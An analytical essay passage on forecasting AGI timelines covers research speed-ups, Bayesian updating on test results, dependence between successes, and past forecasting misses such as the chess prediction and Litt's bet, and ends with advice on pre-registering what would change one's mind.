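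The trials count against the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, though, because such a system is defined as working without people. The trials used already released models, and Anthropic's staff described "signs of life" in more autonomous work by the company's newer internal models. Even so, going from near chance on TASTE to better than the best human teams within about a year would require judgement to improve much faster than it visibly has.

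### Computing power and slow experiments

Better judgement might not be enough, because researchers also spend time waiting. An experiment that AI sets up in an afternoon may still need weeks of training on thousands of chips. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October, while the models improved only about twice as fast as before. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but one would expect such a gap if waiting slows progress.

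Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the original work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. Overall progress then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If s is 12 and the overall speed-up is 1.7, f must be about 0.45. Even infinitely fast AI could then raise the speed-up only to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, and the explosion would already be nearly over. But staff may overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If it makes them only twice as fast, f is about 0.82, and the ceiling is 5.7. The present rate of progress is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it how much faster progress could get.

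The fraction isn't fixed, either. A model that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, and a more efficient training method lets the same chips run more experiments. Lifland and colleagues count this kind of skill as research taste, which is partly why they give it so much weight. They stress that making all of AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because most of the computing power stays the same.

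METR saw no evidence of a limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these limits several times during the study and isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so this is one of the hardest parts for outsiders to judge. AI as Normal Technology adds that new limits may show up only after the current ones disappear, and that some research will need data from experiments in the physical world. A laboratory can't make cells grow or batteries age faster by adding more agents. Waiting for such experiments would delay AI in medicine or materials more than AI research itself, which runs almost entirely on computers.

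### What tests of scientific reasoning add

A test of discovery in an invented world adds almost nothing to METR's study as evidence of how fast AI research is moving now. We couldn't tell from a model's score in DiscoverPhysics, whether 26% or 50%, if Anthropic is improving its models 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before.

Such tests could still help predict whether the pace will increase. METR (2026) notes that an acceleration can be measured only after developers have built the better model. A forecaster would like to know earlier whether models are acquiring the skills that people now supply, such as giving up a theory that the data contradict or running the one experiment that could refute it. Transcripts from the invented worlds show whether models have those skills more clearly than a benchmark index does.

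Trials of AI research test the same skills on the work that matters, so they deserve more weight where they exist. But they are slow, expensive and few, and they quickly become outdated. By the time Epoch AI tested two newer models, both had learned the answer. Testers can instead invent a world with new rules in an afternoon and run a model through it hundreds of times.

So a jump in invented-world scores would be a reason to repeat the research trials immediately. The jump alone should hardly change the forecast date, because developers could have trained models on similar worlds and the scores don't account for time spent waiting for chips. If models also began to pass new trials of open-ended research, that would be strong evidence for the growing multiplier that the shortest forecasts need.

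## How far a test result should move a forecast

People who argue about AI test results often say that a result has shortened or lengthened their timelines, but rarely by how much. A short calculation can answer that. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4:

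posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

Let S be the claim that LLMs can reach AGI without a further breakthrough, which is the fourth step of the argument. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. A forecaster gives S a probability of 0.5. She thinks AGI has a 0.6 chance of arriving within five years if S is true, and a 0.2 chance if S is false. Her forecast is

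0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

A new model then takes a test of discovery. She expected it to pass with probability 0.8 if S is true and 0.4 if S is false, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2. The model passes. The odds on S go from 1 to 2, which is a probability of 2/3, and her forecast becomes

2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.47

A failure would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, which would have lowered the probability of S to 1/4 and the forecast to 0.30.

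Counting cases gives the same answer. S holds in 500 of 1,000 imaginary futures, and the model passes in 400 of those 500. It also passes in 200 of the other 500. AGI arrives in time in 240 of the 400 (60%) and 40 of the 200 (20%). That makes 280 of the 600 futures in which the model passes, or 47%.

The 0.4, the chance of a pass when S is false, should account for doubts about the first three steps. A model might pass because it is good at science but bad at most other work, or because it does well only in small, tidy worlds. The more likely such explanations are, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1 and the less a pass should move the forecast.

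Suppose instead that the test is perfect and a pass proves S. Her forecast then rises to 60%, because 0.6 is the probability she gives to AGI by the forecast date if S is true. No test of what LLMs can become will raise it further. She would need evidence about speed, the subject of the fifth step. If such evidence persuaded her to replace the 0.6 with 0.8, her original forecast would rise from 40% to 50% without any test, a bigger change than a pass on the imperfect test produced. Someone who expects AGI around 2045 even if S is true might use 0.1 instead of 0.6, and proof of S would leave that person's forecast at 10%.

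The calculation assumes that the result affects the date only through S. A pass that comes years earlier than expected also suggests fast progress, so it should raise the 0.6 a little. But a trend across many scores measures the speed of progress much better than one test does.

### When a pass counts for more than a failure

In the example, a failure lowers the forecast by ten points and a pass raises it by only seven. She thought a pass more likely than not (0.6 overall), and the less expected result always moves a forecast further. This is because the two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the present one: 0.6 × 0.467 + 0.4 × 0.30 ≈ 0.40. If they didn't, she would already have a reason to change her forecast before the test.

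The table keeps her other numbers and varies the test.

| Test | Chance of a pass if S is true | Chance of a pass if S is false | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.8 | 0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 41% | 30% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.05 | 54% | 37% |
| Impossible to pass if S is false | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 33% |

For anyone who expected LLMs to master formal mathematics without becoming AGI, another famous proof is an easy test and should move their forecast by only about one percentage point. The world in which models had to invent the idea of a hidden worker is a hard test. Every system has failed it under the standard conditions, but failing a hard test is only mild evidence against S, while passing it would be strong evidence for S.

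The forecast also depends on the prior. After the pass in the first row, someone who already gave S a probability of 0.9 raises their forecast from 56% to 58%, and someone who gave it 0.1 raises theirs from 24% to 27%. So two people can agree about what a test shows and still have forecasts about 30 points apart.

### Ten successes in one field

If one pass doubles the odds on S, ten passes multiply them by 1,024, nearly proving S, but only if the passes are independent. Passes are independent if, once we know whether S is true, one pass doesn't help us predict the next.

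Successes in a single field usually share a cause. Suppose that if S is false, there is a 0.4 chance that training on checkable problems has made models good at the whole field. If it has, they pass every test in the field, and otherwise they pass none. If S is true, the chance that they pass every test is 0.8. The first pass guarantees the other nine, so ten passes have a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as one. Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes.

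OpenAI's October release of proofs shows how counting each result as separate evidence can badly distort a forecast. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families, all from one model and most from one prompt. If each family gets a likelihood ratio of just 1.01, which is almost no evidence, together they multiply the odds by about 40 (1.01^372) and raise S from 50% to 98%. The model had also tried about 4,000 problems, so anyone who counts its successes one by one has to count its thousands of failures the same way.

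Successes by different companies' models are not much more independent. In August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had shown that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, also by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. Several models already had the ability, presumably because the companies train on overlapping text in similar ways.

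The Riemann proof is better evidence than the earlier ones in one respect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, points out in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that people named this problem decades in advance as the warning sign to watch for. A company therefore could not have picked it afterwards from a list of lucky successes. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything that can be tested definitively, including the work of improving AI. But heavy training on checkable problems would explain this proof just as well as the earlier proofs. A success that such training would not explain, such as a model running the café well for a year, should move a forecast more than another hundred theorems.

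### Short timelines without this argument

The forecaster's 0.2 is the chance that AGI arrives within five years even if LLMs lack something essential. This is close to the 22% implied by the historical pace of breakthroughs if exactly one breakthrough is missing. Completely refuting S would therefore lower her forecast from 40% to 20%, which is still a serious chance.

That chance could be higher if LLMs help to find the missing idea. If she puts it at 40%, her forecast starts at 50%, rises to 53% after a pass and drops to 45% after a failure. If LLMs do help, a good result would also be evidence in a second way, because a model that discovers things well is more useful to the people looking for the idea.

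The best-known short forecasts don't rest on tests of discovery either. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the project's original model used the time horizon of coding agents to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Even proof that scores in invented worlds are meaningless would not change that forecast.

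### What chess was supposed to prove

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote an early chess program, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In a 1958 paper they suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. That same year Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, and no computer beat the world champion until Deep Blue in 1997, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*.

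In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion 29 years after that deadline, but their larger mistake was about what a win would show. They in effect assumed that a machine without something like general intelligence had almost no chance of playing at that level, which would have made a win nearly decisive evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, a method they had not taken seriously enough, so its win was very little evidence of general intelligence.

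Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a related mistake in 2016, when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation. He says that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his picture of the profession on one former student, who disliked people and had found a job only interpreting images. Hinton says AI is now replacing that part of the work, with about a hundred systems approved in the United States. His prediction about the task was roughly right, though early, but he overestimated how much of the job it made up, which is a mistake at the third step.

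### "Precisely zero" insights

The opposite mistake is to read too much into what AI has not yet done. In early 2025 the researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that LLMs had memorised more than any person could dream of and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He called this a crux, meaning that his wider view depended on it.

Demski, who debated Benson-Tilsen later that year, asked whether anyone had a counterexample. His own example was a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. An LLM reportedly proposed a cause and a change to the setup, the change fixed the problem, and the chemist could find no trace of the idea online. Readers suggested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM wrote millions of programs, a few of which produced a new result in combinatorics. A sceptic objected that the LLM was only one part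 of a system that engineers had built for the purpose.

In a third example, mathematicians credited LLMs in a paper with an interesting conjecture and a cleaner proof of it than their own. The LLMs had also produced many bad proofs, and the mathematicians had picked out the good one. Wyeth said this shifted his view slightly. In what now looks like a perceptive warning, the reader who had raised the example said that if people credit every joint insight to the human until a model can do the whole job alone, the last stage will look like a sudden leap, even though the model had been doing much of the work for some time.

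Others noticed the same absence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in April 2025 why models that had absorbed so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. In June, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) found no case of an LLM producing a new conceptual idea and predicted years of dispute over how much credit models deserved. It guessed that pure mathematics would be the easiest place to start. In *AI daydreaming*, Gwern suggested that the reason may be that a released model can't learn from its own work, and compared this to severe amnesia. To Gwern's knowledge, no person with that condition had ever produced a major new idea.

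About a year later, models that still could not learn from one session to the next were settling open conjectures. Wyeth had told Demski's readers that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had invented the conjecture for that purpose. The unit distance result met that standard in May 2026. But he had also described the standard as producing conceptual knowledge, and a sceptic can reasonably say that nobody has clearly seen an LLM do that.

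These observers were close to right about the facts in early 2025. Those facts should have lowered a forecast only slightly, because reasoning models were only months old and a clear insight was not very likely by then even if S was true. The hard test in the table is a fair match for this case, and a failure there lowers the forecast from 40% to 37%. The lack of a clear insight also soon became weaker evidence, since developers were about to replace the models it described.

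*LLM Daydreaming*, a post that discusses Gwern's essay, distinguishes the claim that LLMs never have insights from the claim that they don't have them reliably. A few good examples refute the first claim and so rule out a fundamental incapacity for insight. The second claim is about rates, and it remains open when GPT-6 Astra solves two of 68 hard problems. The post adds that an inability in practice can matter nearly as much as one in principle.

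### A bet that ended early

Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes Daniel Litt's three-to-one bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Litt would pay $750 if AI could autonomously write number theory papers that he judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay him $250. At those odds Litt breaks even if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding, so he must have thought the chance was lower.

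Litt had expected for months to lose, and he conceded in early August 2026, although he said no model had yet met the terms. OpenAI had just announced its ten results, and he thought a qualifying paper would come very soon. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), written a month later, takes as its premise that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics.

His explanation of the mistake is more useful than the date. In 2025 the models knew far more than any mathematician and still did not do good mathematics, so he assumed they lacked several skills. Some of those skills turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because a model that is superhuman in some ways can make up for what it lacks in others. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now says is "definitely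 not true". In August he thought the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

Litt was wrong about how soon a model would pass the test and how much passing would mean. He had treated the *Annals* paper as a test of general mathematical ability, much as an earlier generation had treated chess as a test of general intelligence. Progress was faster than he expected, which is a reason to forecast earlier dates, but the test was also less informative than he thought, which is a reason to change the forecast less when a model passes it.

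### How recent forecasts have scored

Many others expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He finds that the public and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and many readers accused him of falling for hype.

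The table combines his figures with others. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the odds on the Mathematical Olympiad. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that include the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

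| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When will AI solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium problem? | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |
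| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040? | Median expert 60% | It did, in 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |

Todd had given only a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. This doubt about the second step proved too strong in mathematics.

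These misses are weaker evidence that forecasts of AGI are also too late than they appear to be, because they are no more independent than the proofs. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so anyone who made the same choice would have forecast too low on almost every row of the table for the same reason.

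Forecasts have also been much more accurate on some questions than on others. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. One-year forecasts have done fairly well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. For a simple computer-use test, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 62% and the result was 82%.

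So the record supports a higher figure for speed, the forecaster's 0.6, particularly for abilities that are easy to check. It is much weaker evidence about whether S is true, because nearly all the surprises were in mathematics, code and revenue.

### The panel that says 2050

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

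Much of the gap comes from this survey's definition of AGI. The AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in one occupation is enough to delay the milestone, so an AI that ran the best research laboratory in the world but gave poor legal advice would not qualify.

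Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80%. They then gave a year, assuming this would happen. The experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For someone who holds both median views, the overall chance by 2039 is 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. A majority might also take years to agree that such a system exists after it has been built.

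Even so, the two groups' forecasts differ by more than their definitions can explain. The AI Futures forecasters also think AI may well beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as broad as the panel's.

The timing explains a little more, because the survey closed on 11 May 2026, before any of that year's three famous proofs. Three days earlier, METR had added a model with an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, already close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert had predicted for the end of December. If the panelists repeated the exercise now, many would probably choose earlier dates. But faster growth in the software time horizon and a few famous proofs are weak evidence about every non-physical occupation, and a panelist whose doubts concern the occupations where AI progress is slowest could reasonably keep a forecast near 2050.

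### Saying beforehand what would change your mind

In much of this history, people decided what a result meant after they had seen it. eggsyntax and his collaborators tried to prevent this. They registered the procedure for their pilot experiment with number rules in advance, and *Numberwang* asks readers to do something similar for the larger experiment that was to follow, by stating how general they think LLMs' reasoning is and what result they expect. The suggested answers range from failure by every model to success at the level of present human science. The last and most important question is whether a very different result would shift the reader's view and, if not, how the team could change the experiment so that it would.

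That last question is useful because it exposes views that no result could change. But it covers only reasoning, and *Numberwang* goes further when it interprets success. It warns that models might need several orders of magnitude more scale before they could do important research alone, then says that early signs of ability suggest this will happen in the relatively near future without major breakthroughs. A reader who accepted both claims would be moving from a best score of four out of ten to a conclusion about dates, with no figure for the fourth or fifth step.

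In a more demanding version, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how much progress would accelerate if certain hypothetical test results occurred (METR, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, 2025). Answering such questions requires forecasters to quantify what each result would mean before they learn which one is real.

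A useful commitment names the test, the deadline, the number of attempts, the help a model may have, and who decides whether it passed. It also gives the chance of a pass if S is true and if S is false, and the forecast that would follow each outcome. For example, the forecaster from the worked example might write:

*By the end of 2027, a publicly available model will solve at least half of 40 new worlds that each require it to invent a missing concept. It gets one attempt at each, and the testers will create the worlds after its release. I give this a 0.35 chance if LLMs need no further breakthrough and 0.05 if they do. If it happens, my forecast of AGI within five years goes from 40% to 55%. If not, it goes to 36%.*

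These numbers are consistent, because her overall chance of a pass is 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.3625 = 0.40, which is her present forecast. If she had put 55% after a pass and 40% after a failure, the average would be above that, and she would have to either raise her forecast today or accept that a failure counts against S. Creating the worlds after the model's release addresses Sotala's worry that laboratories train on published puzzles. She should also say how little a second pass on similar worlds would add, or a developer could push her forecast to the cap by running the same kind of test every month.

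Litt's bet had a deadline, a judge and money at stake, but he still chose a test that meant less than he thought. A forecaster can allow for this by naming, before the test, the shortcuts that would make a pass weaker evidence. She might say that a pass will move her forecast to 42% if the model just tried every known kind of law until one fit, and that she will read the transcripts to check. If she names the shortcut only after the model has passed, nobody else can tell whether she learned something about the test or just changed her standard after the model met it.
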